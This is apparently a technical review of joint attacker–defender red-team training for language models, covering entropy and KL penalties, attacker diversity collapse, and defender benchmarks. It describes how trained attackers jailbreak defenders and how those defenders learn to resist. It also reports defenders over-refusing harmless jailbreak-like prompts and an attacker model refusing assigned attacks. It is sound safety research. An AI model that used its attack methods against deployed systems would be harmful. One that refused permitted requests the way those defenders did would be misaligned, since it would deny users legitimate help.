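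*PISmith* switches off its entropy bonus when entropy rises above a cap. The attacker trained without entropy control ended with entropy about twice that cap. If Bullwinkel and colleagues had kept the cap instead of raising it to 2.0, the bonus would probably never have switched on, even though the attacks had already lost the kind of variety that mattered.

A short calculation shows how entropy can stay high while strategies disappear. If each prompt belongs to exactly one strategy, its entropy splits into two parts:

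H(prompt) = H(strategy) + average of H(prompt | strategy)

The choice among eight strategies contributes at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, to the entropy of an attacker's prompts. A 60-token prompt with an entropy of 1 nat per token has a total entropy of 60 nats. An attacker that abandons seven of its eight strategies therefore loses at most 2.08 of those 60 nats, and it can recover them by raising its entropy by 0.035 nats per token, for instance by varying its adjectives. An entropy bonus rewards both kinds of variety equally, and rewording is usually easier because it need not reduce the attacker's success.

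The same arithmetic limits what a KL penalty can do. If the reference uses eight strategies equally often, an attacker that uses only one of them, and otherwise writes as the reference does, has a divergence of 2.08 from it. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.21 units of reward. Since the method rescales rewards to a standard deviation of one, a strategy that scores half a standard deviation above the rest earns 0.5 units more, which exceeds the penalty. The optimal attacker would use that strategy e⁵, or about 150, times as often as each of the others. It is unsurprising, then, that the attacker collapsed despite its penalty, as did the one that Perez and colleagues trained, which kept using the word "invisible".

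This experiment is a limited test of *PISmith*. The bonus covered only five tokens, and the attacker had plenty of successes to learn from, whereas *PISmith* addresses a defender that blocks almost every attack. A bonus that keeps an attacker from getting stuck early may do little for one that already succeeds most of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the signal has to be defined in terms of strategy or meaning. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones or from others in the same group, or giving the attacker several sets of instructions during training. The novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues are an example of the first approach, and in their experiments those rewards increased variety more than the entropy bonus did.

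### Where attacks become narrower

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the collapse with publicly available models. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker trained against a smaller Phi-4-mini defender and was rewarded only for successful attacks. To measure variety, Tava took eight attacks on each of 26 harmful requests, computed the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request, and divided it by the same figure for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety. After 24 attacker updates, three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt had risen from almost zero to between 58% and 85%.

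The follow-up *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) examined which part of the training loop causes the loss of attacker diversity. It compared one run with a defender that also learned, one with a frozen defender, and one with a learning defender and half the attacker's learning rate. The table shows success against the untrained defender.

| Run | Variety kept at iteration 12 | Variety kept at iteration 24 | Iteration 24, adjusted for attack length | Share of attacks that succeeded at iteration 24 |
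|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Learning defender, half attacker learning rate | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 53% |

Training the defender delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, partly because the attacker learned more slowly. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker had kept less variety (0.75) than the full-rate attacker with a learning defender (0.93), although each figure comes from only a few checkpoints.

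Tava checked six possible causes against records of every attack:

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to block attacks until only a few kinds still work | Variety fell sooner with a frozen defender |
| Some attacks work better than others whatever the training | Attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often in every run |
| The reward reinforces whatever has succeeded | Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general from the first iteration, with 70% to 93% of the spread |
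| The limit of 512 attacks per update selects an unrepresentative sample | The selected attacks were about as varied as the rest |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-rate attacker had only small updates and still lost 29% of its variety |
| The measure mistakes longer attacks for less varied ones | Adjusting for length removed part of the decline, and about half of it in the half-rate run |

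The second and third causes work together. Some patterns have an advantage, and a reward for success alone makes them more common in the next round. By the last few iterations against the learning defender, 83% to 88% of training attacks began with the same four words.

This account is plausible but not established. Each condition had only one run, and two runs with identical settings through the second iteration differed by 0.16 at that point. Tava did not test the account directly by changing the reward. In the three earlier runs, a strategy's advantage among successful attacks also barely predicted whether it became more common in the next iteration.

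The KL penalty is missing from the list of causes because its coefficient, β, was 0.005 in every run, so the study cannot show whether a larger penalty would have preserved variety. The formula for the best attacker suggests that 0.005 was too small to matter. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which is at most 0.5 for a pass-or-fail reward, so even a five-point advantage becomes a difference of at least 0.1. With a difference of 0.1, the best attacker would multiply that opening's odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, at β = 0.005, but by only 2.7 at β = 0.1.

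A larger β could therefore hold back patterns with a small advantage, but it would also hold back rare attacks that work much better than the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that β = 0.1 does not guarantee variety. A reward for novelty addresses the problem more directly, because it reduces a pattern's advantage as the pattern becomes more common.

### Variety from a moving defender

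Liu and colleagues propose a different source of variety, a defender that learns to resist whatever attacks currently work. They compared Self-RedTeam, which trains the attacker and defender together, with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender drifted toward a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seed requests were about something else. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning.

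This appears to conflict with Tava's finding that both kinds of attacker end up equally narrow, but the difference may be due to timing. At iteration 12, Tava's attacker with a learning defender was also much more varied than the one with a frozen defender, so anyone who stopped there would have reached the same conclusion as Liu and colleagues.

The defenders also differed in how fast they learned. Tava's defender took only about 12 small optimization steps after every two attacker updates, and late in training 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against it, so the attacker was under little pressure to abandon its most common pattern. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles and learns from both throughout training. Tava notes that stronger or more frequent defender training might change the result.

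Even a fast-learning defender mainly forces the attacker to change over time. An attacker could use one strategy until the defender blocks it, then switch entirely to another. Its attacks would look varied across the whole run, but the defender would be training against only one kind at any given step. Training against several defenders at once, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, could reduce this problem if the defenders have different weaknesses. *PISmith* describes an industrial example, OpenAI's GPT-Red, in which one attacker trains against a population of defenders.

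### When high perplexity means novelty

Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 24.74 for attacks from joint training and 8.62 for those from the attacker with a fixed defender. They interpret the higher figure as a sign of novelty, but a supporter of fluency rules might think it shows the attacks becoming less readable.

Both values are far below the perplexity of random tokens, which can be in the millions, and 24.74 is close to the 20 used earlier for ordinary text. The logarithms of the two values differ by 1.05, so tokens in the joint-training attacks were on average about a third as probable as those in the other attacks. That is compatible with less formulaic writing. An average can still hide a short burst of random tokens inside fluent text, so checking the least likely tokens would make this interpretation safer.

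Perplexity also does not measure whether an attacker is varied, because it reflects only the cross-entropy term in the KL divergence. The hypothetical attackers below have perplexities close to the two reported values, except for the last, which writes gibberish. All figures except perplexity are per token.

| What the attacker writes | Entropy | Cross-entropy with the reference | Perplexity under the reference | KL divergence |
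|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many prompts in a familiar style | 1.9 | 2.2 | 9 | 0.3 |
| One familiar prompt, repeated | 0 | 2.2 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Many unfamiliar but readable prompts | 2.4 | 3.2 | 25 | 0.8 |
| One unfamiliar but readable prompt, repeated | 0 | 3.2 | 25 | 3.2 |
| One gibberish string, repeated | 0 | 10 | 22,000 | 10 |

A perplexity of 25 could come from either an attacker that produces many new kinds of attack or one that produces a single odd kind. The first is more likely for Self-RedTeam because measurements showed variety in the meaning of its attacks.

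The table also weakens the claim that a KL penalty punishes novelty. The attacker with many unfamiliar prompts diverges less from the reference model than the one that repeats a familiar prompt, because its higher entropy more than offsets its higher cross-entropy. The penalty is largest for an attacker whose prompts are both unfamiliar and narrow in range. This is a problem early in training, when an attacker that has just found its first unusual prompt that works has had no chance to find variations on it.

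### Attackers trained with no KL penalty

Like *PISmith*, *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) left out the penalty, in this case to save the computation of running a reference model. It trained ten small adapters for Mistral-7B, each for a different style of attack, such as role play or slang. The reward was 1 if a safety classifier, Llama Guard, classified the attack prompt itself as unsafe, so training did not involve the target model.

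The attacks remained fluent as measured by perplexity, which was between 1.85 and 3.5 in the main results, far below that of most methods in the comparison. However, Ziakas and colleagues computed these values with their own trained attacker. When a model scores its own samples, cross-entropy equals entropy, so the values measure how predictable the attacker's output is under its own probabilities. An attacker that always wrote the same string of gibberish would get a perfect score of 1.

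A separate experiment provides better evidence because it used Mistral-7B as the scoring model. When the attack styles were chosen at random, perplexity rose from 2.45 before reinforcement learning to 2.65 after it, while the share of first attempts that drew no refusal from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 38.5% to 55.8%. Training without a KL penalty therefore did not produce gibberish here. Each adapter made only one pass through the data, so a longer run could still drift further.

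*Red-Bandit* gets its variety from its design, which uses a separate adapter for each of ten attack styles. If one adapter collapses onto a single prompt, the other nine styles are unaffected, but the system cannot add an eleventh style. The paper reports how evenly the system uses the ten styles, which does not measure variety within each style.

A selection rule then decides which adapter to use against a given target, which again involves a tradeoff between success and variety. One rule picks the style with the best record so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it used a single style for 76% of its attacks. The other rule favors styles it has tried less often, and its most common style accounted for only 17%.

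With one attempt per request, the first rule did better than the more varied rule against three commercial OpenAI models, for example 36.6% compared with 29.8% on GPT-4o. With ten attempts, the more varied rule did better on two of the three, including GPT-4o, where it reached 93.3% compared with 85.6%. Variety somewhat lowers the success rate of any single attempt, and its benefit depends on how many attempts the tester can make.

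## The case for penalizing the defender's drift during attack training

A defender usually starts as a chat model that people already want to use, so any change that does not help it stop attacks may make it worse. An attacker, by contrast, has to move away from its starting model to be useful. Even *PISmith*, which drops the KL term for attackers, accepts it in ordinary alignment as a guard against reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward.

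Attack training commonly penalizes the defender for drifting from its instruction-tuned starting model on the answers it gives. The reasoning is that the smallest change that stops the attacks should reduce the model's abilities the least.

### Why a small change should cost little

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that earns the same expected reward, because a policy with equal reward and lower divergence would score higher.

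A small divergence also limits how much accuracy the defender can lose. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence over whole answers to a question is 0.02, the defender's chance of answering correctly can have fallen by at most 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 0.5 the limit is 50 points, and from 2 upward the inequality gives no useful limit.

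This guarantee holds only for prompts on which the divergence is small. The divergence has to be large on a prompt that previously succeeded as an attack. For example, raising the share of safe answers from 1% to 100% requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for the harmless prompts in the game, where the answers should not change. Extending the argument to prompts outside the game requires assuming that a defender whose game answers have changed little has also changed little elsewhere.

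Some evidence from safety training without an attacker fits the argument. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares versions of Llama-2-7B trained to refuse unsafe requests. The version trained with Safe-DPO ended at a KL divergence of 2.69 from the starting model and won 15.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons against it, where 50% would mean equal quality. The version trained with the paper's own method ended at 0.15 and won 45.0%. It was also safer, with 96.6% harmless answers against 78.6%. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that drift caused the drop in quality.

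### How β works inside AdvGame's loss

The main example in joint training is AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues. For each attack prompt, a judge picks the better of the defender's two answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the defender on the resulting pairs. AdvGame sets β to 0.1 for both models, but its loss has no separate penalty term.

Call the winning answer w and the losing answer l. The loss depends on how far training has shifted the log odds between them away from the reference model's:

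m = log( D(w|x) / D_ref(w|x) ) − log( D(l|x) / D_ref(l|x) )

loss = −log σ(β · m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This loss follows from the penalized objective. At that objective's optimum, the difference in reward between two answers equals β · m. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge picks the first answer with probability σ(difference in reward). Substituting β · m for the difference gives a predicted probability of σ(β · m), and the loss fits this prediction to the judge's actual choices. Under that assumption, the loss has the same optimum as the objective with an explicit penalty.

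β determines how soon the push to separate the two answers fades during training. The push on m is proportional to σ(−β · m), which starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, this factor falls to 0.27 at m = 10 and to 0.007 at m = 50. With β = 1, it falls to 0.007 at m = 5.

The value at which m would settle depends on how consistently the judge chooses. If the judge prefers the same answer a fraction p of the time, the expected DPO loss is lowest at m = log( p / (1 − p) ) / β. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version with identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with a squared error. The standard IPO loss is lowest at m = (2p − 1) / (2β).

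| How often the judge prefers the same answer | Best m under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best m under IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| Always | no limit | 5.0 |

With a perfectly consistent judge, DPO therefore sets no limit on the defender's drift, whatever the value of β. An explicit penalty with β = 0.1 and rewards that differ by 2 would stop the drift at 20. Paulus and colleagues note that DPO's implied reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term. In practice, DPO's weakening updates and the end of training, after at most 1,000 steps or 48 hours, also restrain the model.

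The two versions of AdvGame performed similarly on Qwen2.5-7B. Both had an attack success rate of 4.7% on HarmBench. The IPO version did slightly better on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests (64.4 against 61.3), and slightly worse on the BBH reasoning tasks (62.7 against 64.5). So a finite limit on drift made little visible difference. The limit may also have been looser than the table shows, because the formula printed for AdvGame's own IPO loss has an extra β, which would raise the last entry from 5 to 50.

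### What AdvGame's defenders gained and lost

During training, the attacker rewrote the plain harmful and harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The top four rows of the table give attack success rates on fixed adversarial prompts, so lower is better there, while higher is better in the other rows.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame |
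|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning | 68.1 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 29.4 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, helpfulness | 29.9 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
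| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

These are large gains in safety with a small loss in ability. The clearest loss was on BBH, where the Qwen defender's score fell by 3.6 points. The defense failed most clearly against DAN attacks on Llama, which still succeeded 42% of the time.

The penalty cannot explain the rise on Arena-Hard, since it can at most preserve the reference model's abilities. The reward is a more likely cause. On harmless seeds, the judge picks the more direct and helpful of two answers, and Arena-Hard also uses a judge model to compare answers. The reward may also account for part of the ability that AdvGame preserved.

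A variant of AdvGame trained with GRPO also suggests that β was not decisive. It uses the same β of 0.1, but its judge scores each answer instead of comparing two. On Llama, it cut attack success to 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, but Arena-Hard fell from 33.6 to 20.7 and AlpacaEval 2 from 29.9 to 18.3. The same β may not penalize drift equally in two different losses, but a β of 0.1 does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

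AdvGame's reward also favors more change than stopping an attack requires. On harmful seeds, the judge's instructions assign 3 to 5 points out of 10 to a plain refusal, and 8 to 10 to an answer that engages with the topic and redirects the user. The original Qwen model already resisted about 88% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests. On many of those, AdvGame encourages the defender to replace its usual refusal with a longer kind of answer, so the reward and the penalty conflict even where there was no safety problem to fix.

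### Over-refusal despite the penalty

The Llama defender's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless but jailbreak-like prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On XSTest, where harmless requests contain alarming words, its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The defender had apparently learned to refuse prompts based more on whether they were structured like jailbreaks than on whether they contained alarming words.

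If the Llama attacker seldom wrote such prompts, as Paulus and colleagues think, that also explains why the penalty did not help. Where the reference model complies 98.8% of the time, a defender that always refuses has a KL divergence from it of at least log(1/0.012), or about 4.4. At β = 0.1, an explicit penalty would subtract at least 0.44 from the defender's reward, in addition to the reward lost by refusing. Neither reduction occurs for prompts that never come up in the game.

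Adversarial training has also made models other than AdvGame's defender refuse harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts alone, and its refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. A control run with the same kind of adapter had at most a sixth of the effect on these refusals for the hardest prompts, so the adversarial data was the main cause. Paulus and colleagues tested three earlier defenses built on the similar Llama-3-8B. These complied with between 11.2% and 68.0% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, less than AdvGame's defender did, but all three kept the success rate of DAN attacks to 1% or less.

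A known remedy is to add varied harmless prompts structured like jailbreaks to the training data. Paulus and colleagues left it out because they wanted to study the game by itself.

### Sampling from a moving average

AdvGame also restrains its models in another way. The attack prompts and answers that go to the judge come from a moving average of each model's weights instead of its current weights. After every update, the system computes

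new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

Paulus and colleagues call γ a decay rate and set it to 0.95. This usually means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so it would lag the current model by about 19 steps. Their printed formula instead puts 95% of the weight on the current model, which would make the lag about a twentieth of a step, too little to explain the effect they found.

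The idea comes from Nash-MD, an algorithm that samples from a mixture of the current model and the reference. Calculating that mixture exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so the moving average serves as a loose approximation. The reference always keeps its share of the exact mixture, but with a lag of 19 steps, the starting weights make up only 0.6% of the moving average after 100 steps. The moving average therefore keeps the model close to its recent versions, while the frozen reference remains in the loss.

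The table compares versions of the Qwen defender. Its first three columns of figures are attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 29.4 | 55.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 30.7 | 61.3 |
| Same, without the moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 27.3 | 60.6 |
| Same, judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 29.2 | 56.3 |
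| AdvGame with GRPO, no moving average | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and the moving average | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% | 32.6 | 56.4 |

Removing the moving average harmed safety far more than ability. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose almost sixfold, while Arena-Hard scores barely changed. One would not expect this from an anchor meant to protect ability. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model sampling from its latest weights overfits to recent changes and becomes unstable. The experiment removed the average for both attacker and defender, so it does not show which of them needed it. Varying the decay rate in a small sweep made little difference.

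With GRPO, sampling from the moving average had the opposite effect. It made the defender more useful but left its HarmBench result slightly worse than the original model's. DPO can learn from pairs of answers that another model wrote, but GRPO works best on the current model's own samples. The benefit of the moving average therefore depends on combining it with a preference loss such as DPO.

### AdvGRPO's defender

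AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, includes a KL term in the loss, with β = 0.05 for the defender and 0.1 for the attacker. The reference is the same model with its adapter switched off, so training doesn't need to keep a second model in memory.

Harmless requests make up half of each defender batch, and the KL term covers the answers to these too, so AdvGRPO's penalty already extends to some ordinary requests. The researchers also stopped training early, at the checkpoint where the attacker's success leveled off, because they feared that further training would overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

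They trained Qwen2.5-7B defenders against attackers of two sizes.

| Measure | Original | Defender, 7B attacker | Defender, 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Compliance, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
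| Compliance, XSTest | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| IFBench | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

General ability hardly changed, while safety improved a good deal. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report higher compliance on XSTest than AdvGame's 81.2%, but they took that figure from the earlier AdvGame paper, where the original model scored 82.4%, compared with 95.6% in their own. Relative to its own baseline, AdvGame lost 1.2 points, while one AdvGRPO defender lost none and the other lost 2.0. The attack success rates should also be compared with caution, since the original model's HarmBench figure is 18.8% in one paper and 31.6% in the other.

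The stronger attacker produced a safer defender that refused more harmless prompts. This seems to conflict with the view that over-refusal comes from a weak attacker. A difference in design may explain the result. AdvGame's attacker disguises both harmless and harmful seeds, but AdvGRPO passes harmless requests to the defender unaltered. AdvGRPO's defender therefore sees elaborate framing only around harmful requests, and training against a better attacker may make it more likely to treat such framing as a sign of harm.

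In an ablation with three random seeds per version, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time: the separate normalization of each reward, the ten-step turns between the two models, and the attacker's head start. WildJailbreak attack success averaged 21.8% for the full method and between 22.9% and 32.1% for the others. Two of those averages had standard deviations of 15 and 17 points, so the ranking is uncertain. MMLU scores stayed between 73.3 and 73.5 in every version. All versions shared the KL term, the harmless half of each batch, the low learning rate and the adapter, and any of these could be what protected general knowledge.

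### The missing comparison

An experiment would settle the matter if it trained the same defender against the same kind of attacker at several values of β, including zero, and compared attack success with ability. No published experiment in joint training appears to do this. Paulus and colleagues say they tuned their settings extensively but report results only for β = 0.1, and the ablation of AdvGRPO holds β fixed. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), which also trains attacker and defender over several rounds, ablates the search for attacks, the weighting of training examples and the repeated updates. In that paper, freezing the attacker raised attack success by 12.8%.

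Work on prompt injection has the same gap. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) collects successful attacks on tool-using agents and then trains the agents to resist them. How much ability the agents lost depended on which attacks they were trained on. With the same reinforcement learning procedure, Qwen3-4B went from completing 61.9% of ordinary tasks to 54.6% after training on one method's attacks and 60.8% after training on another's. The order was reversed for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 40.2% to 29.9% with the first method's attacks and 25.8% with the second's. The defender ablation adds a reasoning step and a reward for individual tokens, which together raised the number of completed tasks from 58 to 63 out of 97.

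In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison that varied the training objective instead of β and measured drift. They trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 attacked tasks with DPO, with supervised fine-tuning, and with an objective that makes the model reproduce its original predictions. They then measured the KL divergence per token on 500 harmless questions outside the training data. It was 0.001 for the last objective, about 0.029 for DPO and 0.044 for supervised fine-tuning. Over a 300-token answer, DPO's figure adds up to nearly 9. DPO's loss includes a reference model and supervised fine-tuning's does not, yet drift on these questions was only about a third lower with DPO. They caution that their analysis does not prove that drift causes a loss of ability.

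The closest thing to the missing sweep comes from a method without an attacker. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that chat models are more certain of their words when they refuse than when they give harmful answers. They therefore used GRPO on 15,000 prompts to reward low entropy, with no judge or safety labels. Their sweep of β shows the pattern that advocates of the penalty would predict. The scores match those of their Llama-3.1-8B model. Before training, 15.7% of attacks on that model succeeded, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods.

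| β | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | BBH down 5.6 points, and HumanEval, a coding test, down 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | ability maintained |
| 0.005 | 1.7% | highest scores in the sweep, 71.6 on BBH and 61.3 on HumanEval |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | safety training held back |

Between the extremes, a fivefold increase in β lowered safety by less than one percentage point. The penalty therefore reduced safety only slightly over a fairly wide range, but making it too weak was harmful.

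The numbers may not carry over to joint training. A reward for certainty applies to every prompt, harmful or not, and Shen and colleagues found that their model started refusing some harmless questions during training. The certainty reward also directly opposes the part of the KL penalty that rewards entropy, which probably makes the results unusually sensitive to β. In AdvGame and AdvGRPO, the judge rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, so a defender with a weak KL penalty has less to gain from refusing them and may lose less ability.

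## The case for anchoring the defender on ordinary prompts

A KL penalty on answers to attacks resists the very changes that safety training is meant to produce, and it limits drift on ordinary requests only indirectly, through the weights that both kinds of answer share. Some researchers therefore measure drift on harmless prompts from outside the game. In its pure form, the defender then maximizes

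(average of R_D over attack prompts) − μ · (average KL divergence between D and D_ref over ordinary prompts)

where μ sets the weight of the anchor.

If training could adjust the answer to each prompt independently, and no prompt belonged to both sets, the best defender would give the highest-scoring answer to every attack and answer ordinary prompts exactly as the reference model does. Raising μ would not reduce robustness, and the term that weakened Self-RedTeam's safety theorem would disappear. In a neural network the two goals can compete, so the size of the tradeoff has to be measured. The objective also lacks one protection, because the defender can answer attacks with gibberish if the judge accepts gibberish as safe.

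The choice of where to measure drift predates chat models. According to *InstructReplay* (2026), Learning without Forgetting (2016) matched the old model's outputs on inputs from the new task, while Dark Experience Replay (2020) stored the old model's outputs on examples from earlier tasks.

### Self-RedTeam's two anchors

Liu and colleagues use both kinds of anchor in Self-RedTeam. One is a KL penalty with β = 0.01 on everything the shared model writes, as attacker or defender. The attacker rewrites half of the seed requests, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. These include plain harmless requests, which make up a quarter of the defender's prompts, so the penalty already covers some ordinary use.

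The other anchor is optional supervised training on the model's own earlier answers, known as self-distillation. It uses 30,000 harmless prompts, half from WildJailbreak and half from HelpSteer3, a collection of general requests. Both of Self-RedTeam's roles write private reasoning before their public text, so the training examples need reasoning too. Liu and colleagues build them as follows:

1. The initial model answers the prompt in its usual chat format.
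2. In a new session, the same model reads the prompt and the answer and writes reasoning that could have led to that answer.
3. Classifiers remove harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which make up less than 3% of the total.
4. The model trains on the remaining examples at the same time as it plays the game, and each update combines the two gradients.

### Self-distillation as a KL penalty

Supervised training minimizes the average of −log D(y|x) over the answers in the dataset. When the reference model wrote those answers, this average splits into two parts:

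average, over y sampled from D_ref, of −log D(y|x) = KL(D_ref ‖ D) + H(D_ref)

The reference model's entropy H(D_ref) does not depend on the defender, so minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the KL divergence. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for models that train on their own samples. Self-distillation is therefore a KL penalty on ordinary prompts, with the average taken over the reference model's answers instead of the defender's.

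Self-RedTeam's version departs from this by filtering the answers and using a different format. The filter has little effect because, if it removes 3% of the answers to each prompt, the target's divergence from the reference model is only log(1/0.97), or 0.03. The format matters more, because the penalty in the game compares the defender with the initial model when both reason before they answer. The self-distilled answers come from the initial model in its usual format, without reasoning, so they anchor the defender to the model that people were already using. Ignoring the reasoning can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so the loss also limits how far the final answers drift.

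The direction of the KL divergence affects how strongly the penalty discourages over-refusal. Suppose the reference model answers a harmless request 99% of the time and refuses it 1% of the time.

| Defender's chance of answering | KL(D ‖ D_ref), as in the game's penalty | KL(D_ref ‖ D), as in self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 9.1 |
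| one in a million | 4.6 | 13.6 |

The game's penalty is more sensitive to mild over-refusal than the self-distillation loss is, but it levels off at 4.6, which is only 0.046 units of reward at β = 0.01. The self-distillation loss keeps growing as the helpful answers disappear.

### What self-distillation restored

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

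| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.91 | 80.4% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 37.73 | 79.9% | 78.8% | 30.8% | 94.8% |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning | 20.99 | 69.1% | 78.9% | 27.2% | 95.5% |
| Self-play with hidden reasoning and self-distillation | 38.09 | 74.3% | 78.9% | 37.2% | 96.9% |

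Self-play with hidden reasoning lowered the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 16 points, and self-distillation recovered all of them. A weak KL penalty cannot fully explain this loss of conversational quality, because the version without hidden reasoning used the same β of 0.01 and lost nothing on AlpacaEval 2.

The reasoning format may have caused part of the loss. The original model might already have scored lower when using this format, but the ablation does not include that baseline. The game's penalty could not have corrected such a loss, because its reference model reasons in the same format, but self-distillation could, because its target answers came from the usual format.

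On this model, omitting the hidden reasoning worked better than repairing the damage with self-distillation. Attack success was six points lower and the IFEval score was more than five points higher, while conversation quality was about the same and compliance with harmless prompts was two points lower. Omitting hidden reasoning worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, whose compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.4% to 52.8%, although its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by only 1.4 points. With hidden reasoning and self-distillation, it complied with 93.6% of the harmless prompts.

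### The price in robustness

For Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation raised attack success from 27.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 4.0% to 10.6% on the DAN prompts. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models. Each cell gives results for the original model, self-play with hidden reasoning, and self-play with self-distillation added.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
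|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.1 → 14.3 → 21.2 | 86.6% → 51.0% → 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4 → 20.7 → 34.9 | 86.4% → 31.8% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 → 17.7 → 21.4 | 67.5% → 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 19.2 → 10.5 → 16.3 | 99.1% → 53.6% → 24.0% |

The models with ordinary safety training became 3 to 17 percentage points less resistant. The Llama model without refusals became more resistant, but it also complied with fewer harmless prompts (80.6%, down from 91.8%).

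It isn't clear why self-distillation lowers robustness. The examples contain only helpful answers to harmless requests, which may make the model more willing to answer in general. But when Liu and colleagues trained the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks, adding the same examples lowered attack success on WildJailbreak in all five models, slightly in some and substantially in others. Self-distillation therefore seems to lower robustness only when the defender trains against an attacker that is also learning.

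One possible reason is that both roles share a model, so an anchor to polite answers also restrains the attacker. Behavior does carry over between the roles. Late in training, the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks it was asked for, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less. But self-distillation hardly changed the variety of the attacks (0.863 against 0.866) in the one model for which Liu and colleagues report it. Using two separate models, as in AdvGame, would allow anchoring the defender without affecting the attacker.

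Even with self-distillation, the 14B defender was safer than the original model. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Judges not used in training scored both tests, so the gains do not come only from exploiting the training judge's scoring.

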